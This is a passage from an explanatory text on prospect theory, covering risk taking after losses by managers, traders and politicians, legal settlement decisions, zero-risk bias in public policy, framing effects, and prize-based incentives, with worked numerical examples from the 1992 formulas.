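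All 17 models forecast the choices poorly, and many did worse than random guesses, although some of the measurements correlated with how much insurance people bought. The models predicted the wrong direction for people's response to a change in the chance of loss, and they greatly overestimated the response to price. Forecasts improved when Jaspersen and colleagues made the models less sensitive to price.

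## Do managers and investors take more risk when they are losing?

Prospect theory implies that people who are losing will accept gambles they would otherwise refuse. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formulas show how large this effect is in Kahneman and Tversky's business venture example. Someone who has lost 2,000 must choose between a sure gain of 1,000 and an even chance of gaining 2,000.

- Kate has accepted the loss and counts from her present position. For gains, an even chance has a weight of .421, and 2,000 feels 1.84 times as good as 1,000. The gamble is worth .421 × 1.84 = .77 times as much as the sure 1,000, so she takes the 1,000.
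- Leo still counts from where he was before the loss. He sees a sure loss of 1,000 or an even chance of losing 2,000. For losses, an even chance has a weight of .454, so the gamble is only .454 × 1.84 = .84 times as bad as the sure loss, and he gambles.

Kate would swap the gamble for a sure 750 or so. Leo would want almost 1,200, although the money on offer is the same.

The formulas also imply that Leo becomes more willing to take ordinary bets. Someone who has just lost $100 and has not come to terms with the loss needs a possible win of only about $74 to take an even chance of losing another $100, compared with $274 for someone who has lost nothing. Kahneman and Tversky proved a more general version of this result and cited racetrack betting as support, since people bet more on long shots as the day goes on. Most bettors are behind by the last race, and only a long shot can win back a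 day's losses with a small bet.

### Managers' answers to questions about losses

Researchers have tested whether business people react to losses like the students and university teachers of 1979, mostly by asking them about imaginary investments.

*Two-Piece von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions* (Fishburn and Kochenberger, 1978) reviews 30 utility curves, all covering changes of many thousands of dollars. The data were sufficient to show the curve's shape on both sides of the reference point for 28 people. Eighteen of these 28 curves were convex for losses, which indicates risk seeking, but only 13 of the 18 also indicated caution about gains.

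The combination of caution about gains and risk seeking for losses was the most common of the four possible shapes, but 10 of the 13 people who had it were in a 1966 study by R. Swalm. Among the 11 people from studies of oil and gas drilling and of investment in the chemical industry, only one had this shape, while seven had the reverse, with caution about losses and risk seeking for gains. Fishburn and Kochenberger acknowledge that their sample was not random. Almost all the curves were steeper for losses than for gains, typically by a factor of nearly five, so loss aversion was much more consistent than gambling on losses.

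In *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980) used a larger sample of 224 managers from the United States, Canada, West Germany and the Netherlands. A computer first offered each manager a choice between a sure loss of, say, $10 and an even chance of losing $20. If the manager gambled, the computer raised the chance of the larger loss and added a possible gain to keep the average loss at $10. A manager who stopped gambling when the chance of losing $20 reached 80% must have felt that losing $20 was only 1.25 times as bad as losing $10.

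By this measure, 71% of the managers were risk seeking for losses. Some groups imagined investing their own money, and others their company's, with losses in the thousands or millions of dollars. The share of risk seekers ranged from 55% in the group with millions at stake to 83% in two of the groups investing their own money.

The experimenters then told the group with millions at stake that losing $20 million would cause their company severe cash problems and possibly bankruptcy. The choice was now between a sure loss of $10 million and an even chance of losing $20 million. Laughhunn and colleagues report that 64% switched to risk aversion, presumably 64% of the managers who had been risk seeking, since only 55% of the group had been. The result supports Kahneman and Tversky's suspicion that people stop gambling when a loss would be intolerable.

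Results for oil executives were more mixed. Wehrung (1989), in *Risk Taking over Gains and Losses*, asked 113 senior executives in Houston and Calgary about a drilling venture in which their company had invested $60 million. They stated the lowest price at which the company should sell its share in several situations with different prospects. The table shows four of these situations, using the 1992 formulas. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and a negative price means accepting a loss to get out.

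| Prospect | Expected value | Executives' average price | Price implied by the formulas | Risk seeking | Risk averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of gaining 60 | 15 | 18.7 | 15 | 39% | 27% |
| 75% chance of gaining 60 | 45 | 42.0 | 32 | 24% | 33% |
| 25% chance of losing 60 | −15 | −13.3 | −15 | 39% | 17% |
| 75% chance of losing 60 | −45 | −35.3 | −35 | 54% | 9% |

The remaining executives were risk neutral. For the likely loss, their average price was almost exactly what the formulas imply for a typical student. For the likely gain, they were far less cautious than the formulas imply, perhaps because they were used to valuing ventures by their average return.

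Tversky and Kahneman cite this study as support for the fourfold pattern, but few individuals showed it. When the chance of the gain or loss was 75%, 23% of executives were cautious about the gain and risk seeking for the loss, and 3% were the reverse. When the chance was 25%, the shares were 12% and 11%. The answers of 52% of the executives were fully consistent with expected utility theory, if utility can depend on gains and losses. Professional experience may matter too. Wehrung mentions an earlier study in which casualty underwriters, who price other people's losses, were more often cautious than risk seeking about losses.

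These answers may be a poor guide to what managers do at work. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* concludes that managers have risk preferences but do not form them by weighing average results against variance, as theories of choice assume they do.

### Companies with poor returns

In 1980, the management scholar Edward Bowman reported that, within most of the industries he studied, companies with higher average profits also had steadier profits. This was puzzling because investors normally expect higher returns for taking more risk. Bowman later suggested that troubled companies seek risk. In 1988, Avi Fiegenbaum and Howard Thomas used prospect theory to refine the idea, treating the typical return in a company's industry as its reference point. Both below and above that level, companies further from it had more variable returns.

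An industry benchmark is a sensible reference point. Kahneman and Tversky note that an entrepreneur who is surviving a slump better than competitors may see a small loss as a gain. But both results could occur even if no one was reacting to a loss.

Bowman's pattern appears if some companies occasionally have a disastrous year. Suppose one company earns 12% every year, and another earns 12% in four years and loses 28% in the fifth. The first has an average return of 12% and no variation, while the second has an average of 4% and a standard deviation of 16 points. The bad year lowers the average and raises the variation, whatever the cause of the loss.

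Fiegenbaum and Thomas's pattern can come from chance alone. Suppose that all companies have a true average return of 12%, but annual returns have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points at half of them (the steady companies) and 20 points at the other half (the volatile ones). Over five years, nearly all the steady companies will average between 10% and 14%. About 22% of the volatile ones will average less than 5%, and another 22% more than 19%. A researcher who compared five-year averages with variability would find the most variable profits among the worst and the best performers, even if no company had changed how much risk it took in response to its results.

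A better test would check whether riskier decisions follow poor results, and would measure risk from the decisions themselves, such as acquisitions or drilling, rather than from later swings in profit.

### Trying to break even

Coval and Shumway (2005), in *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, used records of individual trades to study proprietary traders at the Chicago Board of Trade, who trade for their own or their firm's account. After losing money in the morning, the traders regularly took above-average risks in the afternoon. They bought contracts at higher prices than had prevailed shortly before, and sold them at lower prices.

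According to a summary by CFA Institute (2005), Treasury bond traders took significantly more afternoon risk after morning losses than after morning gains. Volatile markets could make both mornings and afternoons riskier, but volatility produces large gains as well as large losses, so it would not readily explain this difference. The prices that losing traders set also reversed more quickly, because other traders recognised what was happening and traded against them. The data covered too short a period to show whether this behaviour makes prices more volatile.

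People who have just lost money may turn down some gambles but accept one that could win it all back. In 1990, Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson reported experiments on people who had just lost $30. Only 40% accepted an even chance of winning or losing $9, but 60% chose a one-in-three chance of winning $30 over a sure $10. Thaler and Johnson called the appeal of a gamble that could wipe out the loss the break-even effect.

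The 1992 formulas imply that someone who still measures outcomes from their position before the loss should accept both gambles. Most people refused the first, which suggests that they do not simply add each new outcome to the old loss. After a loss of $30, losing another $9 may hurt more than usual, while winning $9 does little to make up for the loss. The chance to end the day even seems to have a separate appeal, so the earlier example of someone accepting a $74 win against a $100 loss probably overstates how much risk people take after losing.

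### Paper losses and realised losses

Some experiments have found that people take more risk after a loss, and others that they take less. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, traced the disagreement to whether the loss was final. A loss is realised when the person closes the position or hands over the money. Until then it is a paper loss. Using new and existing data, Imas found that people avoided risk after a realised loss but took more risk after the same loss on paper.

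Prospect theory can explain the difference if realising a loss moves the reference point. Suppose Maya can bet on fair coin tosses at a casino. The 1992 formulas imply that she would refuse a single $10 toss but accept a plan to bet $10 and, as long as she wins, stake everything on the next toss, up to five tosses. The plan has a 1-in-32 chance of winning $310 and otherwise loses $10. The formulas give the plan a positive value because they give the small chance a weight of about .10.

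Now suppose Maya loses the first toss.

1. According to her plan, she should leave.
2. If she still counts from the $0 she started with, leaving means a sure loss of $10.
3. Another $10 toss offers an even chance of losing $20 or getting back to zero, which the formulas rate as only .84 times as bad as losing $10 for sure. She stays.
4. If she pays the $10, walks out and treats the matter as closed, her reference point resets. A new $10 toss is again a bet to win or lose $10, and she refuses it.

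Maya's plan and her later choice conflict, so if she foresees this, she may want to commit herself in advance, such as by bringing only $10. Resetting the reference point only returns her to her usual caution, so if people become more cautious than usual after a realised loss, something else must contribute, such as the extra pain of losing again.

Later experiments found the effect only under some conditions. Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber replicated Imas's study and found that people also took more risk after paper gains than after realised ones. But the effect appeared only for positively skewed gambles, which usually bring a small loss and occasionally a large win, and it was reliable only when money physically changed hands. In Nielsen (2019), *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, participants mostly chose gambles with the opposite skew, which usually bring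 a small gain and occasionally a large loss. They took less risk after losses and more after gains, and it made little difference whether the results were realised or on paper. Gambles with that skew can rarely win back a large loss at once, so they are of little use to someone who wants to break even.

Investors usually choose when to sell, so those who realise a loss may differ from those who hold on. *Fully Closed Individual Responses to Realized Gains and Losses* avoids this problem by studying people whose mutual funds closed and paid out their money. Investors reinvested less of the money after a loss than after a gain. Taxes and portfolio rebalancing could not explain the difference. The result fits the idea that a realised loss makes people cautious.

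### Owners with nothing left to lose

A person can have a good reason to gamble on losses if somebody else will pay for them. The owners of a company with limited liability lose at most what they have invested, and its creditors bear any further loss.

Suppose a company owes its creditors $100 million and has $90 million left. The owners can close it now or put the $90 million into a project with a 20% chance of returning $200 million and an 80% chance of returning nothing.

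| Amounts in millions of dollars | Total | Creditors receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close now | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Project succeeds (20%) | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Project fails (80%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average if they gamble | 40 | 20 | 20 |

On average, the project loses $50 million, but the owners gain $20 million and the creditors lose $70 million. Any owner who prefers more money to less should choose it, however risk averse, because it never leaves them with less than closing would and sometimes leaves them with much more. Their utility can be concave in their own wealth, as expected utility theory usually assumes, and still be convex in the value of the company, because they receive nothing until the debts are paid.

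A manager's career can work in the same way. Suppose Nina is 2,000 short of her annual target and will lose her job if she misses it by any amount. If she can choose between a sure 1,000 and an even chance of 2,000, only the gamble can save her job. If the job matters enough to her, she should take the gamble, even if the chance falls to 30%. This choice makes sense without a distorted view of probability or a special reference point.

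These explanations predict the same behaviour as prospect theory in many companies, so finding that struggling firms take risks does not show which is right. Several kinds of evidence can distinguish between them.

Limited liability encourages gambling only when a company is close to being unable to pay its debts, because its creditors then bear much of any further loss. This cannot easily explain Coval and Shumway's result, since a trader who is down for the morning normally still bears the afternoon's losses. It also cannot explain why students gamble over small sums. Career pressure might affect traders who work for a firm, but it does not apply to the managers who imagined investing their own money, most of whom were also risk seeking.

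Owners protected by limited liability should find a gamble more attractive when its worst outcome is bankruptcy, because the creditors then absorb part of the loss. The managers in Laughhunn and colleagues' study instead became more cautious when bankruptcy was possible. They may have been thinking of the jobs they would lose, or of the company as a whole.

A shift in the reference point explains why turning a paper loss into a realised one should make people more cautious. Limited liability and ordinary career incentives do not explain this, because realising a loss does not change who pays for the next one.

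Someone like Leo may stop gambling if an adviser restates his options in terms of final wealth, a remedy Kahneman and Tversky suggest. The owners in the table would gamble however their options were described, because they have already compared how much money they would end up with.

The evidence from experiments and traders therefore supports a psychological effect well, but it does not show how much of the risk taking in failing companies comes from that effect. Near bankruptcy, the psychological effect and the financial incentive from limited liability often both encourage risk taking. To separate them, researchers could compare companies that are equally far below their profit targets but have different amounts of debt. If limited liability is responsible, only the heavily indebted companies should take more risk.

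### Projects judged one at a time

Prospect theory also implies that managers will be too cautious about projects that will probably succeed. In 1993, Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo argued that firms make this worse by treating each project as unique, even though they will face many similar choices and could cover the losses from failures with the gains from successes.

Suppose a company has 20 divisions. Each can choose a safe project that earns $1.2 million or a risky one with a 75% chance of earning $2 million and a 25% chance of earning nothing. The risky project earns $1.5 million on average, but under the 1992 formulas it is worth only about $1.05 million to a manager who considers it in isolation. All 20 managers choose the safe project, and the company earns $24 million.

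If all 20 chose the risky project, the company would earn $30 million on average. The chance of earning less than $24 million would be about 4% if the projects succeed or fail independently. Someone who applied the same formulas to the combined result would value it at about $29 million and choose the risky projects. Combining the projects reduces the risk less if their outcomes are linked, and very little if, for example, all 20 need the same oil price.

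When losses are likely, judging projects separately has the opposite effect and leads managers to take too much risk. Suppose each division also has a failing project, which it can close at a cost of $1.2 million or continue with a 75% chance of losing $2 million. To a manager with the 1992 preferences, continuing is as bad as a sure loss of about $1.18 million, so every manager narrowly prefers to continue. The company then loses $30 million on average, instead of the $24 million it would cost to close every project. This recklessness with bad projects costs it an average of $6 million, as much as its managers' timidity about good ones.

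A division manager may also have personal reasons for caution. The company can absorb five failures in 20 projects, but the five managers responsible may lose their bonuses or their jobs. Walls notes in *An Examination of Risk Propensities in an Organizational Context*, a study of the oil company BP Exploration, that earlier research typically found division and lower-level managers more risk averse than top managers. Separate evaluation and career risk both fit this finding, since top managers see more projects at once and are less likely to be judged on any one of them. Showing division managers the results of all 20 projects together should make them bolder if separate evaluation is the cause, but if career risk is the cause, the company would have to change how it rewards them.

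Kahneman and Lovallo argued that people who see a project as unique also ignore how similar projects turned out, so their forecasts are too optimistic. They did not conclude that firms take too little risk overall. If the true chance of success in the example were 60% rather than the 75% managers expected, the 20 risky projects would earn $24 million on average, the same as the safe ones, with a 40% chance of earning less. The managers' caution would then have cost the company nothing, and encouraging them to take more risk without correcting their forecasts could leave the company worse off.

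## What do these patterns mean for law and public policy?

In a lawsuit over money, one side faces a possible gain and the other a possible loss of the same size. The fourfold pattern therefore implies that the two sides will value the trial differently, even if they agree on the odds. Safety agencies and governments take risks on behalf of other people, so they must also decide whether to follow those people's decision weights.

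### Settling or going to trial

Suppose Olga sues Paul for $100,000. A settlement gives her a sure gain and him a sure loss, while at trial she wins either everything or nothing. The table applies Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formulas and ignores legal costs.

| Olga's chance of winning | Average award | Least Olga would accept | Most Paul would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $90,000 | $68,000 | $75,000 |
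| 50% | $50,000 | $37,000 | $41,000 |
| 5% | $5,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |

In the first row, Olga's 90% chance of winning $100,000 has a weight of .71. A sure $68,000 has 71% of the value of $100,000 to her, so she values it the same as the trial. Paul's 90% risk of losing $100,000 has a weight of .77, so the trial is as bad for him as a sure loss of about $75,000. He would rather go to trial than pay the average award of $90,000. They can still settle, but only for at least $15,000 less than that average.

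A weak claim gives Olga the advantage because she overweights her 5% chance of winning and Paul overweights his 5% risk of losing. The least she would accept is more than the most he would pay, so without legal costs they would go to trial. If a trial would cost each of them $3,000, she would accept as little as about $7,000 and he would pay up to about $11,000, so any settlement would exceed the average award.

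Guthrie (2003), in *Prospect Theory, Risk Preference, and the Law*, describes two experiments in which law students played one side of a dispute. The settlement on offer always equalled the average result of a trial:

- Jeffrey Rachlinski offered a $200,000 settlement in a case with a 50% chance of a $400,000 award. Of the plaintiffs, 77% settled, while 69% of the defendants chose trial.
- Guthrie offered a $50 settlement in a case with a 1% chance of a $5,000 award. Here 62% of the plaintiffs chose trial, and 84% of the defendants settled.

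Judges also reacted differently to the two sides. Guthrie, Rachlinski and the judge Andrew Wistrich gave federal magistrate judges a case in which settling was $10,000 better than the average trial outcome, whichever side they considered. Nearly 40% of those who considered the plaintiff's position recommended settling, compared with 25% of those who considered the defendant's. Guthrie fears that judges who encourage settlement will therefore press plaintiffs to accept too little. *Gains, Losses, and Judges* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2018) reports eight further studies with more than 1,000 judges, in which describing a case in terms of gains or losses affected how they evaluated it.

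In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane compared the results of 2,054 Californian cases with the last settlement proposals the two sides had rejected. In 61% of cases, the plaintiff won no more than the defendant had offered, and the mistake cost $43,100 on average. In 24%, the defendant had to pay at least what the plaintiff had asked for, and the mistake cost $1.14 million on average. Rachlinski found a similar imbalance in 656 earlier cases and concluded that defendants seek risk.

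The figures are less damaging to defendants than they look. The averages that Kiser and colleagues report imply that, across all the cases, the mean last offer was about $112,000, the mean award about $536,000 and the mean last demand about $667,000. Plaintiffs gained on average by refusing the offers, because a few very large awards outweighed many defeats. But leaving legal costs aside, defendants would have paid more by accepting every demand than they paid after trial. This suggests that defendants offered too little, but not that they should have met the demands. The sample excludes disputes that settled, so it cannot show how defendants usually behave.

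A plaintiff who has lost $20,000 and settles for $10,000 may see the settlement as a $10,000 loss rather than a gain. *Decision making in civil disputes* (Gilliland and Dunn, 2008) tested the effect of wording on 170 Australian students, who could settle a $20,000 dispute for $10,000 or take a 50% chance at trial. Among plaintiffs, 77% settled when the question described the money as compensation they would receive, and 49% did when it described the same results as lost income. Among defendants, 70% settled when they read about new income they would keep, and 43% did when they read about compensation they would pay.

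The students' roles had no consistent effect. Plaintiffs were more willing than defendants to settle in two of the four disputes and less willing in one. In a second experiment, with 408 students, the differences between the roles largely reflected the students' own estimates of their chances of winning, whatever their lawyer had told them. A mediator may therefore achieve more by changing how a client describes the outcome than by assuming that defendants prefer to gamble.

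Legal training seems to reduce the effect of wording only a little. Belton, Thomson and Dhami (2014) found in *Lawyer and Nonlawyer Susceptibility to Framing Effects in Out-of-Court Civil Litigation Settlement* that both lawyers and other professionals were much more likely to settle when a case involved gains rather than losses. Lawyers more often considered the average value of going to trial, and the wording may have affected them less.

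Choices about hiring a lawyer fit the weighting curve poorly. On the 1992 curve for gains, raising a chance of winning from 90% to 95% adds .08 to its weight, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds only .03. People who are almost sure to win should therefore value a lawyer's help more than people in close cases. Liu, Engel and Chang (2025) argue for the opposite pattern in *Retaining Counsel*, based on records of more than 8 million civil lawsuits in mainland China, Taiwan and Japan. They argue that people are most inclined to have a lawyer when they expect a close result. A lawyer may be able to change a close case more than a clear one, which the curve alone does not account for.

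**Paying for a lost chance.** Courts can also change the gamble itself. Suppose a patient had a 40% chance of survival, and a doctor's negligence removed it. Under the traditional rule, the family receives nothing, because the patient would probably have died anyway. Many jurisdictions now award partial damages, here 40% of the full amount. Pressman (2026), in *Probabilistic Tort Law*, proposes extending this "loss-of-chance" rule to all tort cases (civil claims for wrongful harm).

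Masterman (2026), in *Proportional Recovery And Incentives To Settle*, asked people to consider legal disputes under either the traditional rule or a proportional one. Those under the proportional rule were 12 percentage points more likely to settle and would accept offers about 8% smaller. Prospect theory does not obviously explain this. If the average award is the same, a proportional rule makes a trial less risky, which should make a cautious plaintiff more willing to go to court.

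More settlements would save legal costs but would not necessarily make people safer. Shavell (2026), in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, points out that settlement makes suing more attractive, which encourages people to take care, but also makes being sued less expensive, which discourages care.

### Removing the last part of a risk

The weighting curve that explains why people reject probabilistic insurance also implies that they will pay extra to remove a risk entirely.

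Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, surveyed more than 1,500 consumers in Greensboro, North Carolina, about safer versions of an insecticide and a toilet bowl cleaner. Consumers placed extra value on removing one risk completely (a "certainty premium"), but showed no strong sign of paying a further premium to remove two risks at once. They also reacted much more strongly to an increase in risk than to a reduction.

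The purchases were hypothetical, and Viscusi and colleagues did not design the survey to estimate how much the public would pay. A certainty premium can also be sensible, because someone who buys a completely safe cleaner no longer has to worry about it or think about precautions. Others may pay the premium because they overestimate the original risk, or because they know the risk and overweight it.

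An agency can give partial protection the appeal of complete safety through its choice of words. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, describe a study of an imaginary vaccine that cuts the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine more attractive when it was described as fully effective against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it was described as working half the time, although the protection was the same.

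The same preference affects how people want governments to spend money. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther sent a questionnaire about cleaning up hazardous waste to legislators, judges, company executives and others. Surf Wiki's *Zero-risk bias* describes a question of this kind, in which one site caused 8 cases of cancer a year and another caused 4. Two clean-up plans each prevented 6 cases. A third prevented only 5 but made the second site completely safe, and 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the plans that prevented 6.

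The following invented programmes show the harm this preference can do. Each would protect 1,000 people from a fatal illness, and the government can afford only one.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death before | 1% | 5% |
| Each person's risk of death after | 0% | 3.5% |
| Lives saved | 10 | 15 |
| Cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Lives saved per $1 million | 1.0 | 1.5 |
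| Fall in each person's decision weight (1992 curve for losses) | .040 | .022 |

The people in programme A would value their programme almost twice as much as the people in programme B would value theirs. A government that followed their decision weights would choose A, and five more people would die than under B.

American regulators do misdirect cleanup money, but a preference for zero risk is only one possible reason. In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton studied decisions at 130 sites in Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. They found that political factors and biased perceptions of risk largely determined how much risk regulators were willing to leave. Regulators also treated risks to people living near a site the same as risks to people who might live there one day.

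Some of the disagreement over Superfund concerns fairness, not probability. *The Superfund Debate*, published by Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts "population risk", the total number of cases that a clean-up prevents, with "individual risk", the chance that one person becomes ill. A review published by the Independent Institute gives an example in which people face a risk of one in 1,000 at one site and one in 10,000 at another. If 20 people live near the first site and 20,000 near the second, cleaning up the first would prevent 0.02 cases and cleaning up the second would prevent 2. An agency that uses the true probabilities might still start with the first site because it thinks nobody should bear such a high risk.

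### Lives saved and lives lost

An agency that describes a programme by its deaths may get a different public response from one that describes the survivors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and offered one group of 152 these programmes:

- One would save 200 people. It attracted 72%.
- The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. It attracted 28%.

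Another group, of 155 people, read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. This time 78% chose the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university teachers and doctors.

The 1992 formulas are based on choices about money, but they also predict both majority choices here. Saving 600 people feels 2.63 times as good as saving 200, but a one-third chance of saving them has a weight of only .34, so the gamble is worth .88 times as much as the sure rescue. Losing 600 people feels 1.43 times as bad as losing 400, but a two-thirds chance of losing them has a weight of .56, so the gamble is only .81 times as bad as 400 certain deaths.

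The result has held up well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and many colleagues gave a version of the problem to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. They found an effect in the same direction, but about half as large as the original.

Critics have focused on how people interpret the wording. In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), the psychologist David Mandel argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If so, the sure programme is better on average than the gamble in the first version. If they also read "400 people will die" as "at least 400", the sure programme is worse on average in the second version, and people could switch between the programmes without contradicting themselves. In Mandel's experiments, the effect disappeared when the question stated that the numbers were exact, and a further experiment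 showed that most people read the usual wording as a minimum.

The descriptions are also unequal, because the gamble's covers everyone in both cases, while the sure programme's mentions only the 200 who live or only the 400 who die. Anton Kühberger found in 1995 that the effect disappeared when the question gave complete information about each option. But in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* (2016), Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin still found it after telling people how to interpret the numbers.

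Both explanations support having officials state the exact numbers of deaths and survivors for every option. This removes the ambiguity and gives readers both descriptions at once. It matters more than finding a neutral phrase, because "will be saved" and "will die" both suggest a reference point.

### Leaders who are losing

The political scientist Rose McDermott applied the same reasoning to American presidents in *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998), comparing decisions they made when things were going well and when things were going badly. In April 1980, Jimmy Carter had failed for months to free the American hostages in Iran and was losing public support. He approved a complicated military rescue, which failed, and eight servicemen died. McDermott interprets this as a gamble to recover from a loss, and contrasts it with Dwight Eisenhower's caution during the Suez crisis of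 1956, when his position was strong.

Other explanations are hard to rule out in case studies like these. Jack Levy, who helped introduce prospect theory into the study of international relations, has warned that researchers must establish a leader's reference point independently of the choice they want to explain. Otherwise they can call any risky decision a response to losses. Carter was also running for re-election. Like the manager who would lose her job unless she met her target, he may have had good reason to choose a risky plan that could save his presidency over a safe one that could not.

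In experiments, researchers don't have to guess the reference point because they set it. In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Jona Linde and Barbara Vis (2017) asked Dutch members of parliament to choose between standard gambles and to make some hypothetical political decisions. The politicians departed from expected utility theory in the direction prospect theory implies, though somewhat less than other people do. Their reference point seemed to depend more on votes than on policy.

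In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues tested elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Describing outcomes as gains or losses strongly affected the politicians' attitudes to risk. They were also more likely than ordinary citizens to continue with a project because they had already spent money on it. So holding office does not protect people from these patterns. The experiments do not show how often such patterns determine decisions about wars or budgets, since leaders usually make those decisions with advisers and without stated odds.

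### Prizes as incentives

If people overweight small chances, governments and employers could encourage good habits more cheaply with prizes than with fixed payments. Kevin Volpp and colleagues tested prizes in a weight-loss trial published in 2008. Participants who met their target entered a daily lottery with a 1-in-5 chance of $10 and a 1-in-100 chance of $100. The lottery paid an average of $3 a day per ticket, but on the 1992 curve, with a straight value function, a ticket is worth about $7.60.

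Over 16 weeks, people in the lottery group lost an average of 13.1 pounds, compared with 14 pounds in a group who risked their own deposits and 3.9 pounds in a group without incentives. Three months later, the difference between the lottery group and the group without incentives was no longer statistically significant. The trial had only 57 participants and did not compare the lottery with a fixed $3 payment, so the results don't establish that overweighting small chances caused the weight loss. People in the lottery group who missed their target also learned when they would have won, and a wish to avoid regret may have motivated them.

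During the COVID-19 pandemic, Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2022) studied a vaccine lottery in Philadelphia that gave residents of three randomly chosen postal areas 50 to 100 times better odds than everyone else. Vaccinations may have risen slightly in the first area, but the researchers found no overall benefit across the three. Because everyone in the city could win, the experiment tested the effect of better odds, not of the lottery itself. People who react to the possibility of a prize but hardly notice how small the chance is would behave the same way in every area.

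Lotteries have a clearer advantage when used to encourage saving. A prize-linked account replaces some or all of the interest with a chance of a large prize. Savers who overvalue the prize may give up some interest, but they keep their deposits, whereas lottery players usually lose their stake. In *Can Gambling Increase Savings?*, Shawn Cole, Benjamin Iverson and Peter Tufano found that people who opened a prize-linked account at a South African bank increased their total savings by an average of 1% of their annual income. The account also seemed to replace some lottery gambling.

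### Whose weights should an agency use?

A public agency can weight each outcome by its probability, or it can use the weights implied by citizens' choices. Economists usually measure the benefit of a safety programme by what people would pay for it, so the measure includes those weights even if the agency doesn't intend it to. Researchers still disagree about whether the weights express preferences or mistakes.

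One reason for policy to follow people's probability weights, besides respect for their choices, is that fear itself harms people. People who live beside a site with a small remaining risk may worry about it every day. A complete clean-up would end that worry, but a partial one would not.

However, citizens' weights can change when only the description changes. An agency would have to choose between two values for a vaccine that halves a risk, a lower one if it is described as partial protection and a higher one if it is described as full protection against one strain. Tversky and Kahneman use the word "illusion" for the sense of security that the second description creates. Using these weights would also lead an agency to value some people's lives more than others'. In the example of the two programmes, saving a life in programme A would count for more than saving one in programme B, only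 because the people in A faced a smaller risk to begin with.

An agency can take fear into account without using decision weights. Suppose programme A gives its 1,000 residents complete safety but saves five fewer lives than programme B. If the agency values a life at $10 million, A is the better choice only if the peace of mind is worth more than $50,000 to each resident. Officials can ask whether that figure is plausible. Using decision weights instead would hide this judgment inside the estimate of benefits.

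American guidance favours unweighted probabilities. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's 2003 guidance on analysing regulations, tells agencies to generally assume that society is neutral towards risk, and to explain their reasons if they assume otherwise. The budget office replaced the circular in 2023, but a January 2025 presidential order directed it to reinstate the 2003 version.

Tversky and Kahneman doubted that consistency alone could settle which preference to follow. They suggested asking "What will I feel then?" instead of "What do I want now?" For a vaccine, the answer depends partly on how its protection is described, because someone who believes they have full protection may worry less. An agency that chooses the reassuring description gives people that comfort, but may also lead them to take risks with the strain the vaccine does not cover.
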